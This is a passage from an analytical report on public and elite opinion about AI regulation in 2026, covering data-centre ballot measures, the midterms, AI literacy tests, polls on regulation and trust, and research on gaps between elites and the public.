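In the United States, public pressure on AI policy was most effective in 2026 when it concerned local issues. On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, by CNBC's count. They opposed the data centres in nearly every one, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*. They could read an electricity bill and knew which local body to pressure, so they did not need to understand how a language model works.

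Democrats won both houses of Congress on the same day and will take control in January 2027. Candidates of both parties had campaigned on AI, mostly about job losses, utility bills and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. The firm expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas.

Campaign groups spent heavily on both sides. Leading the Future, whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments to help candidates friendly to the AI industry. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. According to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an analysis by the news site Transformer, the industry's groups did poorly and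 the pro-safety groups did well, but AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Because Democrats won by wide margins, a group's record must have depended partly on which party's candidates it had backed.

So far this pressure has mainly affected domestic rules. A ballot measure can stop a building in one town, and Transformer described strong federal AI legislation as much more likely after the election, though it would still need Trump's signature. None of this binds China or shows American negotiators what the public thinks of military AI.

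There is less evidence that voters influenced the agreements with China. In September the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) attributed AI's place at the top of the two leaders' agenda to concern about catastrophic risks. Many voters shared that concern, but so did scientists, officials and people running AI companies. Trump agreed to the incident channel less than six weeks before the election and to the Shenzhen understanding 16 days after it. Electoral pressure might have contributed to either decision, but the timing alone can't show that it did.

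The new Congress will be able to question officials about both agreements and refuse to fund them. It will have less power to make them stricter, because neither is a treaty that needs the Senate's consent.

Domestic rules could eventually have more influence on international ones, as they did with ozone. If Congress required American developers to submit their models for testing, those companies would have a reason to want China to require the same of their Chinese competitors. They would also have a reason to ask Congress to repeal the law on the grounds that it was helping China. American CFC producers lobbied for a treaty when repeal looked unlikely and substitutes looked profitable, and AI companies may not be in that position.

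## What do people know about AI, and what do they want done about it?

The voters who rejected data centres in November could see on their electricity bills what they disliked. It is harder to find out what people know about AI itself, because most surveys ask them to rate their own knowledge.

In a February survey of 5,119 US adults, reported in Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 96% said they had heard or read at least a little about AI. The share who said they had heard a lot was 48%, up from 26% in 2022. Fewer could answer factual questions about AI in a 2023 Pew quiz reported by IT-Online. In that quiz, 42% of American adults knew what a deepfake is (a realistic fake image, video or recording) and 32% knew how large language models such as ChatGPT produce their answers, while 80% knew that Elon Musk was running Tesla and Twitter. People may have learned more since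 then, but the results suggest that someone can hear a lot about AI without learning how it works.

People in poorer countries are less likely to have heard a lot about AI. In a Pew survey of 25 countries in early 2025, a median of 34% said they had, compared with 14% in India and 12% in Kenya.

### Asking people and testing them

Researchers measure AI literacy mainly through self-report scales and tests. The scales ask people how strongly they agree with statements such as "I can distinguish between AI and non-AI devices", while the tests ask questions that have right answers. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, gave both to 288 Taiwanese teachers. One test question listed four tasks related to a video game and asked which one called for setting a chatbot to a high "temperature", which makes its output more varied. The right answer was brainstorming new looks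 for the characters. A teacher could honestly agree with the statement "I am skilled in using AI applications" and still get this question wrong.

Self-report scales are quick to write and easy to score, and until recently they dominated the field. Verí (2026), in *Beyond AI Literacy*, cites a review from mid-2024 that found 13 self-report scales and only three tests.

To validate a test, researchers check that people who get one question right tend to get the others right too, which suggests that the questions measure the same thing. They also check that the questions vary in difficulty, because a question that everyone answers correctly doesn't show who knows more. Then they compare the scores with those from an established test, and ideally with how well people do a real task. Scores on *GLAT*, a 20-question test for students, predicted students' performance on tasks with a chatbot better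 than the students' ratings of their own skill did.

*Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025) describes a 51-question test for adults, which 514 German speakers took. Their scores had a correlation of 0.58 with their scores on another test of AI knowledge and 0.04 with their self-ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

Verí combined this study with two others and found an average correlation of 0.055 between self-ratings and test scores, across 2,765 people. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, about 52% of people with above-median self-ratings would also score above the median on the test, compared with 50% by chance. With a correlation of 0.58, about 70% would. All three studies came from one research programme and used versions of the same self-report scale, so other scales might match test scores more closely. Zhang and colleagues used a different scale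 and found somewhat higher but still weak correlations, from 0.07 to 0.24, between parts of the self-ratings and parts of the test.

A low correlation does not show that people overrate themselves on average, because modest experts could be as common as confident beginners. Zhang and colleagues found teachers of both kinds. Measuring overconfidence requires comparing people's estimates with their results on the same scale. In a 2025 study by Daniela Fernandes and colleagues, 246 people used ChatGPT to help solve 20 logic problems, then estimated how many they had got right. On average they guessed four too many, and those who rated their AI literacy highly judged their scores less accurately. But the study measured overconfidence about a task done with AI, and people may judge their knowledge of AI more or less accurately.

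Self-reports can be useful when they ask about habits. Verí describes a scale that asks people about habits such as checking AI output, and those who scored higher on it were better at spotting false claims in a fact-checking task. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), by contrast, students' ratings of themselves did not predict how they handled AI in a science task or how well they did. People may know more about what they usually do than about how good they are at it.

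The best recent test results for ordinary adults come from a 12-question version of the German test, which 2,131 people took. The median score was 8. Researchers can use the scores to compare people, but not to judge whether the public knows enough, because the people who write a test decide how hard it is.

### Knowing about the rules

None of these results shows whether people have heard of any rules for AI. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) asked 14,239 adults in seven countries three factual questions in December 2025. Respondents had to pick out an AI application (face recognition), an AI company (Anthropic) and a feared consequence of AI (deepfakes) from lists whose wrong answers included, respectively, an electric pencil sharpener, the shipping firm Maersk and the reversal of the Earth's magnetic poles. Only about 23% got all three right. The Anthropic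 question was probably the hardest, especially in China, where the company does not offer its models.

This quiz doesn't test whether people have heard of the EU's AI Act, the Bletchley summit or the Council of Europe's convention. The Pew figures measure awareness of AI and chatbots, not of laws or treaties. These surveys therefore don't show how many people know that such rules exist, and a figure for general awareness of AI is not a substitute.

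### What Americans want

Pollsters asked Americans about AI many times in autumn 2026, after several warnings about AI agents acting on their own. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents.

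The same poll found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% were opposed. 30% wanted American companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reported that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

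In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say too quickly (76% to 54%), but about eight in ten adults, with little difference between the parties, thought the government should make it a high priority to keep AI under human control.

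In October, Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 66% support for more regulation, up six points since December 2025. Navigator is a Democratic-leaning polling project, but 61% of the Republicans it surveyed agreed. The University of Southern California's *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026) reported that 76% of 2,980 Americans surveyed the same month thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI. Among those who used AI every day, the figure was 73%.

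The agreement between these polls is impressive given how much their wording differs, but some of the questions were easy to say yes to. For example, Quinnipiac found that 91% thought it important for the United States to establish "guardrails" for AI. Trump and Xi could apparently agree on guardrails too, because the word is so vague.

### Whom would people trust with the job?

Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, surveyed 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025 through a panel belonging to RAND, an American research organisation. Respondents rated, on a ten-point scale, how important it was for a responsible body to monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems. 78% answered 6 or more, and 48% answered 10. Americans are much less sure who should do the regulating.

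Respondents then said whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" such systems. The choices were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a partnership between government and business, a multinational partnership, no oversight, or none of the above. "None of the above" was the most common answer. Sargent and colleagues interpret it as having no opinion, but it could equally come from people who distrusted everyone on the list. More than half of those who chose an institution chose one of the two partnerships.

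Operating AI is also different from regulating it. A respondent who wanted a private company to run the systems and a federal agency to inspect the company had no way to say so. The result is better evidence that Americans dislike leaving powerful AI under one organisation's control than that they want a multinational regulator.

Navigator asked directly about regulation and let people pick three bodies. Independent experts outside both the government and the AI industry were the most popular choice, at 48%.

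| Poll | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | How much do you trust the leaders of AI companies? | A lot 3%, some 21%, not so much 29%, not at all 45% |
| Labow, on the AP-NORC poll, September 2026 | Which party would do a better job of handling AI? | Democrats 23%, Republicans 21%, neither 39% |
| *Ahead of the Midterms*, October 2026 | Do you trust them to do what is best for society on data centres? | 71% do not trust big tech companies at all; 59% distrust the national government |
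| Navigator Research, October 2026 | Which three would you trust most to regulate AI? | Independent experts 48%, a new federal agency 33%, AI companies 21%, an international organisation 21%, none of those listed 17% |

Independent experts may be popular partly because the term is undefined. A respondent could imagine a university professor, a campaigner or an AI evaluator such as METR. But experts can't compel a company to do anything unless a law gives them that power, and politicians, whom many of the same respondents distrust, would have to pass it. The new federal agency, which came second, is arguably the closest option to experts with legal power.

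### Seven countries compared

Nearly all these polls are American, and academic research also focuses disproportionately on the United States. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and found that 28% covered the United States, compared with 8% for China and 6% for India.

Lundgren and Tallberg's survey allows a more direct comparison because they asked the same questions in every country. They asked people how strongly they agreed that AI requires regulation, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Average agreement was above the midpoint of 4 in every country, though questions in this form tend to exaggerate agreement because some people agree with almost any statement.

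They then ran an experiment in which each person saw nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed to protect people's safety or strengthen innovation, came from governments or technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally. Because the features were random, the difference in how often people chose proposals with and without a feature measures how much that feature mattered to them.

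| Country | Agreement that AI requires regulation (1–7) | Safety over innovation | Governments over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 5.3 | +9 | −3 | +5 |
| China | 5.6 | (+1) | +10 | −4 |
| Germany | 5.3 | +21 | +6 | +4 |
| India | 4.8 | (+3) | (+2) | +5 |
| South Africa | 5.1 | +14 | (−3) | +7 |
| United Kingdom | 5.5 | +22 | +5 | +3 |
| United States | 5.4 | +17 | +3 | (0) |

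The last three columns are in percentage points, and brackets mark differences too small to distinguish from chance. For example, British respondents chose a proposal 22 points more often when it aimed at safety, but this aim made little difference to Chinese respondents' choices.

This fits with an earlier paper, *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), which concluded that people in China and India are often more optimistic about AI than people in the United States and Britain. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India care more about the growth AI might bring. But Chinese respondents agreed more strongly than anyone else that AI requires regulation, so people can evidently want rules mainly for reasons other than safety.

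American and Chinese respondents, whose governments reached the Shenzhen understanding, were the least interested in international rules. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, strongly so for warfare. Americans had no clear preference, even for warfare, the area where people in most of the other countries leaned most towards international rules. This does not show that either public would reject the understanding, because Lundgren and Tallberg described rules agreed by many countries rather than a promise between two.

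The figures for China and India need some caution. As discussed earlier, direct questions can overstate Chinese people's support for their government, which could explain part of the 10-point preference for government rules. The Indian sample came from an online panel, and 58% of respondents had or expected a university-level education. Lundgren and Tallberg gave extra weight to less educated respondents, but there were so few that some counted for about 17 people each. Only 47% of the Indian sample passed a check that they were reading the questions, compared with 61% across all seven countries. Restricting the analysis to people who passed made the overall preferences slightly stronger.

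People's trust in their own country to regulate AI also varies widely. In Pew's 25-country survey, 89% of Indians trusted their country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44% of Americans and 22% of Greeks. Across these countries, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to do so, 37% the United States and 27% China. The gap between India and Greece may reflect Indians' greater faith in their government, but Indians had also heard less about AI, and people who know little about a problem may underestimate how hard it is to regulate.

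### How firm are these views?

Converse's respondents often seemed to answer at random, and there are signs of this in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment. People chose the first proposal in a pair 56% of the time, whatever it contained. Being first rather than second therefore raised a proposal's chance of being chosen by almost 12 percentage points, about as much as aiming at safety instead of innovation (12.5 points across all countries). The proposals appeared in random order, so this does not distort the averages, but many people can't have felt strongly about their choice.

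The preference for safety was about equally strong throughout the survey, but the preference for governments over firms was not. Compared with the first set of comparisons, it was 4 points stronger in the second and 3 points stronger in the third. Since it averaged only about 3 points overall, it must have been close to zero in the first set. People seem to have decided during the survey who should write the rules, which fits with the popularity of "none of the above" in the RAND survey.

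#### When the question mentions falling behind

Americans are less united about slowing AI down when the question mentions competition. In a Politico poll from September 2026, 63% said there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce that risk (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). Trump's voters were particularly likely to prioritise staying ahead of other countries, including China.

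Quinnipiac found 86% support for safety standards even if they slow development, but did not mention falling behind in that question. The difference between the two polls suggests that rivalry matters a good deal. We can't tell how much, because the polls also asked about different policies, and a safety standard sounds less drastic than a slowdown. A better test would describe the same policy to everyone and add "even if the United States falls behind China" for a random half.

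The effect of warnings about falling behind may also depend on who people think is ahead, since those who think China leads believe the United States is already behind. In June, 36% of Americans thought China was more advanced in AI and 12% thought the United States was, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). Another 18% thought they were about equal, and 33% were not sure.

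The share of Americans who say it is important to stay ahead in AI depends on how pollsters ask. Pew Research Center found that 43% considered US leadership in AI extremely or very important. In the RAND survey, 72% rated its importance at 6 or more out of 10. Opinion may have changed in the year between the surveys, but someone only mildly in favour could easily give a 6 and would be unlikely to choose "very important".

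The more concerned people in the RAND survey were about China leading the world in AI, the more likely they were to say they trusted the US government or private firms rather than "none of the above". For each extra point out of ten that people gave the importance of monitoring, their odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" rose by about 23%. Many Americans have both concerns, so a politician could probably shift support for an international body by stressing one or the other.

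#### What "AI" brings to mind

People's answers about AI also depend on what they picture. In February 2026, Pew asked Americans what technology first came to mind when they thought of AI, and 29% named chatbots while 8% named robots or science fiction.

Two well-known polls from 2025 gave very different impressions of American opinion. Ipsos asked whether products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, and 42% said yes and 41% no. Pew found that 50% were more concerned than excited about AI and only 10% more excited than concerned. Part of the difference is that Pew offered a middle option, which 38% chose.

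In *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, Second Raven looked for another explanation. It put the Ipsos statement to 500 American adults in October 2025 and used an AI interviewer to ask what they had been thinking of when they answered. Of those who had considered only how AI affected individuals, 62% agreed that its benefits outweighed its drawbacks and 10% disagreed. Among the 36% of respondents who had also considered effects on society, such as lost jobs and surveillance, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed.

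Second Raven goes too far in concluding that what people had in mind determined their answers, because nobody assigned people to think about one thing or the other. Someone who already dislikes AI may be more likely to bring up its effects on society, in which case the opinion came first. Second Raven also promotes this interview method, so it has an interest in showing that ordinary polls miss something. Still, a person who finds a chatbot useful for writing letters could plausibly answer one way about "AI products" and another about AI in warfare. The first answer reveals little about which military AI agreements that person would support.

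#### One issue among many

People can want action on AI and still not vote on the issue. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported a September poll of 1,502 registered voters in which half said AI was moving too fast, yet AI came last on a list of 13 issues they cared about. The poll was commissioned by a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, who had lost a race for Congress after becoming a top target of the AI industry. Bores would presumably have preferred AI to rank higher, which makes the low ranking more believable.

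A growing share of Americans rank AI among their top priorities for the federal government. In December 2025, 7% put it among the five issues they most wanted the president and Congress to focus on, according to Navigator. That share rose to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October, when AI was level with crime and taxes. Inflation and the cost of living were far ahead at 61%.

This helps explain why AI decided few votes in November. A senator who opposes AI rules that two thirds of voters want may lose very few of those voters if they like the senator's record on prices and jobs. The senator is more likely to lose votes among the smaller but growing group who rank AI among their most important issues.

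### What follows from a large majority for unspecified rules

A person can sensibly want clean drinking water without knowing the legal limit for lead, and a government that ignores that wish is failing them. But they can't tell from their tap water whether the limit is low enough, and a pollster who asked people what the limit should be would mostly collect guesses.

Most Americans want more regulation of AI, and the evidence for this is consistent among people of both parties and regular users of the technology. This demand doesn't seem to come from ignorance. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, people who answered all three factual questions correctly supported regulation more than the others did, by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, after adjusting for education, income and several other differences.

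The polls are much weaker evidence of support for any particular rule. The 86% who favour independent safety standards might disagree sharply over who should write them, whether a company that fails to meet them should have to withdraw its model, and whether they should cover small developers. A campaign group that cites the 86% as support for its own bill assumes that people would still agree after hearing the details. Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents were not very selective either, since even proposals with the less popular features got average ratings on the supportive side of the scale.

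This leaves governments free to design good rules or to pass ones that require little. Voters who want "guardrails" but have no particular ones in mind may settle for very little, as many participants did in Tingley and Tomz's climate experiment. About eight in ten Americans want their government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. The Shenzhen understanding sounds like what they want, but they cannot tell whether it is without knowing what the two presidents meant by "involved".

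## How far apart are elites and the public?

If presidents, ministers and treaty negotiators share the public's opinions about AI, it matters less that few citizens follow their meetings. Researchers have surveyed both groups on foreign policy since the 1970s but only recently on AI, so the older surveys are a useful place to start.

### Confidence in international organisations

Dellmuth and Tallberg, working with Jan Aart Scholte and Soetkin Verhaegen, surveyed 599 elites in Brazil, Germany, the Philippines, Russia and the United States between 2017 and 2019. They compared the elites' answers with those of nearly 8,900 citizens of the same countries, surveyed at about the same time in the World Values Survey.

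Elites and citizens rated their confidence in the UN, the IMF, the World Bank, the World Health Organization, the World Trade Organization and the International Criminal Court on a scale of 0 (none at all), 1 (not very much), 2 (quite a lot) and 3 (a great deal). Elites averaged 1.8 and citizens 1.4. The gap was widest for the UN (0.6) and narrowest for the World Trade Organization (0.3). Among elites, government officials were furthest from the public and civil society leaders were closest. Officials do most of the negotiating on AI, so the negotiators may be the elites whose confidence in international organizations differs most from the public's.

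In the Philippines, citizens had slightly more confidence than elites in international organisations overall (by 0.1), because they had more confidence in the three economic organisations and nearly as much in the others. Across the five countries, elites also had more confidence than citizens in their own national governments, again by 0.4. Elites may trust institutions more in general, perhaps because people like them run those institutions.

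The researchers tested four explanations for why elites might have more confidence: they are richer and better educated, and so gain more from a global economy; they are more left-wing or socially liberal; they feel more attached to the world as a whole; or they have more trust in politics at home. The researchers paired every elite with every citizen of the same country and checked whether pairs who differed more in, say, education also differed more in confidence. They found some support for all four. Trust in the national government was the most consistent explanation, except in the United States, where education, satisfaction with household finances and political values mattered more.

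However, a characteristic can explain why elites have more confidence on average only if elites have more of it on average. Education easily meets this condition, and so does trust in the national government. Attachment to the world does not, because the elites felt less close to the world than the citizens. Social values don't either, because 22% of pairs had a socially liberal elite and a traditionally minded citizen, while 26% had the reverse. These two characteristics help explain why some individuals have more confidence than others, but not why elites as a group do.

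About 62% of the elites answered three factual questions about global governance correctly, compared with about 20% of the citizens. But once the researchers accounted for the other characteristics, differences in knowledge were hardly ever related to differences in confidence. Three questions are a crude test of knowledge, and the elites were not a random sample, because there is no complete list of elites to draw one from. Still, the result gives little reason to expect that teaching people how the UN works would raise their confidence to the level found among elites.

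### Different people or different thinking?

Joshua Kertzer, a political scientist at Harvard, argued in 2022 that others in his field exaggerate the gaps between elites and the public. He collected 26 studies in which researchers had run the same experiment on both groups, and checked whether it changed one group's answers or decisions more than the other's.

The effect differed significantly between elites and citizens in 39 of 162 comparisons. With that many tests, about eight would look significant by chance even if the two groups reacted identically. After Kertzer corrected for this, 19 comparisons (12%) remained significant.

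Kertzer also compared the two groups' answers to 1,504 foreign policy questions from American surveys between 1975 and 2018. The correlation between elite and public attitudes ranged from 0.38 in 2016 to 0.80 in 1986. When Kertzer adjusted for demographic differences such as age and education, it ranged from 0.76 to 0.90. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from who joins the elite rather than from anything that happens to them afterwards.

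That distinction may matter more to psychologists than to voters. If ministers oppose inspections of AI laboratories because most ministers are prosperous graduates, their opposition still affects policy. The adjusted figures describe a hypothetical elite that resembles the public in background, but treaties are negotiated by the actual elite. A high correlation between elite and public support can also hide a consistent gap, since the correlation would be perfect even if elite support were 20 points higher on every treaty.

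Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, checked both findings. Of the 162 comparisons, they dropped 23 that they did not consider real political tests, such as placebos, and they combined similar results from the same study. This raised the share of significant differences from 12% to 23%, but elites and citizens still usually reacted alike. Among participants who had received no treatment, they also found a correlation of 0.87 between elites' and citizens' answers, on subjects that went beyond foreign policy.

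Guntermann and Lenz questioned whether most of the experiments had affected anyone. Only 28 treatments clearly changed citizens' responses, and 30 clearly changed elites'. Two groups that both ignore a message will appear to react the same way. When Guntermann and Lenz looked only at the treatments that had clearly affected elites, they found that citizens reacted differently to 63% of them.

The 63% is probably too high as a general estimate, because a treatment picked for its large effect on one group will tend to have a smaller effect on the other. The original 12% is probably too low, because many of the elite samples were small and could easily have missed real differences. These experiments can't show where the true figure lies between the two.

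### What elites think the public thinks

One exception Guntermann and Lenz single out is Steven Rosenzweig's study of candidates who support political violence. Citizens thought such candidates would lose votes, while elites thought, if anything, that violence might help. Politicians who misread voters this way could do harm even without meaning to go against them.

Kertzer, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy*, examined how accurately American elites judge public opinion. They used seven pairs of surveys from 2004 to 2024, covering 4,852 foreign policy elites and 13,687 members of the public. The elites came from government agencies, Congress, universities, think tanks, the media and interest groups. They were asked to estimate what percentage of Americans held a given view on 24 questions, some of them repeated over the years.

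The elites' average estimate of public opinion was close to the truth on only one question. The correlation between their estimates and actual opinion was 0.06, while in comparable studies of domestic issues it was between 0.58 and 0.82. They consistently thought the public was more inward-looking than it was. In 2018 and 2020, at least 94% underestimated how many Americans saw international trade as good for the economy. In 2020, 91% overestimated how many wanted to reduce the country's commitment to NATO.

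To explain this, Kertzer and colleagues use a model that the psychologist Daniel Ames proposed in 2004:

estimate = D × own view + (1 − D) × stereotype + error

D is how similar the observer thinks the public is to people like the observer, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The first term pulls the estimate towards the observer's own view, an effect psychologists call projection. The second pulls it towards the observer's general image, or stereotype, of the public. The more similar the public seems, the more the observer projects and the less the stereotype counts. The error term covers everything else.

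Suppose an official's own support for a treaty on AI inspections is 80 out of 100, and the official's stereotype is of a public whose support is 30. If the official thinks the public is fairly similar (D = 0.75), the official's estimate of public support will be 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 30 = 67.5. If the public seems fairly different (D = 0.25), the estimate will be 42.5. If the public's real support is 70, the second estimate is 27.5 points too low, even though the official's own support is only 10 points from the public's. Real public opinion is not in the formula, so it can improve the estimate only by changing the stereotype. Kertzer and colleagues trace the stereotype of the isolationist American back to the years between the world wars.

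The stereotype seems to have influenced elites' estimates more than projection did. Both supporters and opponents of the policies underestimated public support for outward-looking ones and overestimated it for inward-looking ones. If elites had mainly been projecting their own views onto the public, supporters would have overestimated a policy's popularity and opponents would have underestimated it. Supporters did give higher estimates than opponents, which is consistent with some projection.

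In 2018 the researchers also ran an experiment with 588 elites and 1,000 members of the public. Everyone read about one country invading another. Half read that NATO supported military action to push out the invaders, and half read that NATO opposed it. Participants then said whether they would support sending American forces and estimated how many Americans would. NATO's backing raised public support by 19 percentage points, but it raised elites' estimates of that support by only 4. The table shows how far each group underestimated public support.

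| Who was estimating | NATO supports action | NATO opposes action |
|---|---|---|
| Elites | 43 points too low | 28 points too low |
| The public | 28 points too low | 13 points too low |

Both groups' estimates were too low, so guessing other people's opinions is evidently hard, but elites did worse than the public. People from Congress, who might be expected to know voters best, underestimated NATO's effect about as much as academics did. Errors were larger among elites who thought Americans were generally isolationist and, on the whole, among the most educated.

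None of the 24 questions was about AI, and elites in other countries may have quite different stereotypes of their publics. An American official who assumed that voters have no strong wish for international AI rules might even be right, because Lundgren and Tallberg's American respondents showed no clear preference between international and national rules. But misjudging the public could easily affect AI talks. A negotiator who underestimates support at home also underestimates what Putnam calls the win-set, the range of deals that could win approval at home, and may abandon a deal that voters would have accepted. Educating voters would not prevent this, because the mistake is the negotiator's.

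### Experts, executives and legislators on AI

The most thorough comparison on AI is the Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025). Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October. It drew the experts from authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, which covered policy and ethics as well as engineering.

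| View | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| AI will benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs for truck drivers | 62% | 33% |
| Highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 37% | 57% |
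| More worried about too little government regulation than too much | 56% | About 60% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |

The experts were far more hopeful than the public but wanted regulation almost as much. An official who cited experts' optimism as a reason not to regulate would misrepresent them.

The experts also disagreed a good deal among themselves. Among the men, 63% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36% of the women. If equal numbers of men and women had replied, the overall figure would have been about 50% instead of 56%. Among experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those who worked in business. McClain and colleagues could not adjust for who had replied because nobody knows the make-up of the profession.

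The public's mood has barely changed since 2024. Pew Research Center found that 51% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in August 2024, and 52% in June 2026. Among the experts in 2024, 15% were more concerned and 47% more excited, but AI has advanced a great deal since, so their answers might be different now.

Business leaders are even more enthusiastic. In a survey by the nonprofit Just Capital, 93% of corporate leaders, 80% of investors and 58% of the public thought AI would be a net positive for society, according to Quartz. The public's 58% is far above the 17% in Pew's survey, but the questions were different.

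Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country survey is broader but defines elites more loosely, as anyone with high education, a high income and a managerial or professional job. Many such people have no influence over AI policy. Compared with other respondents, these elites had a weaker preference for safety over innovation and a stronger preference for government rules over company rules. The survey found no significant difference on whether rules should be national or international. Elites' greater confidence in international organisations may therefore not lead to stronger demand for international AI rules, at least among well-off professionals.

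There is much less evidence about lawmakers. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), which reports surveys from 2022 and 2023, identified only one earlier study of American policymakers' opinions on AI. That study surveyed 690 local officials, mainly about adopting technologies such as self-driving vehicles and robotic surgery.

A more recent poll, sent to the 132 members of Ohio's state legislature in March 2026, drew 40 replies. Most respondents used AI in their work and thought it made them more efficient, but Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) described confusion over how to regulate AI and who should do it. Forty volunteers from one state can't represent legislators in general. Still, the confusion suggests that some legislators share the uncertainty of the voters who answered "none of the above" when RAND asked whom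 they trusted to run powerful AI.

### Facts, values and who bears the risk

It is reasonable to read at most a few rows of the Pew table as mistakes by the public, because the two groups disagree about different kinds of things.

Some of the disagreements are about facts, such as whether the United States will have fewer truck drivers in twenty years. AI experts probably have a better idea than the public of when a truck will be able to drive itself safely. But the number of drivers also depends on safety law, insurance, wages and demand for freight, and writing machine learning papers teaches people little about those. The public expected more job losses than the experts overall, but fewer among truck drivers. Better information could narrow a gap like this, and the experts might need some of it too.

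Other disagreements are about values, and technical knowledge will not settle them. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) found that 31% of the 76 AI practitioners surveyed thought companies should be able to train models on public data without the copyright holders' consent, compared with 4% of the 212 members of the public. A novelist may understand how a language model learns from a book and still think that the author should have a say in whether it is used.

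Loakman and Lin conclude that the public needs to be better informed about AI and that practitioners should talk more to people outside the industry. Their results support the second recommendation better than the first. About 30% of their public sample worked in technology outside AI, and their answers did not differ significantly from the rest. If ignorance of technology explained the public's views, these workers should have been closer to the practitioners. They don't work in AI, though, so this is only suggestive. The researchers also recruited through mailing lists, social media and a survey-exchange site, so their percentages may not represent either group as a whole. For example, about half of their practitioners thought AI's effect on society was negative, a much gloomier view than that of Pew's experts.

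The third kind of disagreement arises because AI will affect people differently. In the Pew survey, 76% of experts expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public, and both groups could be right. Suppose everyone agrees that AI will raise the income of one worker in five by $10,000 a year and cut the incomes of the other four by $2,000 each. Average income will rise by $400, so an economist can truthfully say that AI makes the country richer, even though most workers are right that it makes them poorer. The workers who lose income have not misunderstood the economics, and they might want a share of the gains.

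Executives' plans for AI give workers some reason to worry. In the Just Capital survey, executives expected to direct about 28% of the gains from AI to shareholders and 30% to research and development, but only 17% to training workers. Most planned to spend 1% to 5% of their AI budgets on safety, while investors and the public wanted more than 5%, Quartz reported. A company pays the full cost of its safety measures, but other people often suffer much of the harm if it skimps on them. That may explain some of the difference between executives and the public, but not why investors, who ultimately share the cost, agreed with the public.

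Wealth and position may also affect which problems people notice. In *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*, Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) collected hopes and fears from *Time* magazine's interviews with the 100 people it named the most influential in AI in 2023. They showed these in pairs to 330 Americans chosen to resemble the population. Participants imagined looking back from ten years in the future and chose which of the two aims they wished society had spent money on. The researchers checked whether the hopes and fears that a group of influential people mentioned most often also ranked near the top for the public.

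Those under 38 came closest to the public, followed by academics and non-billionaires. Older people were furthest away, and billionaires and people who worked in Silicon Valley also tended to score poorly. The priorities of women and people of colour on the list did not closely match those of women and people of colour in the public sample. A more varied elite may therefore not automatically think more like the public, although Kertzer's adjusted figures might suggest that it would.

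These findings call for some caution because *Time*'s journalists tailored each interview to the person's achievements, so what someone mentioned depended partly on what the journalist asked. Every item in the vote also came from the influential people, so a fear held only by the public could not appear in the results. Moreira and colleagues suggest that influential people call for regulation partly to draw attention away from making money. That may be true of some of them, but we can't establish it from magazine interviews.

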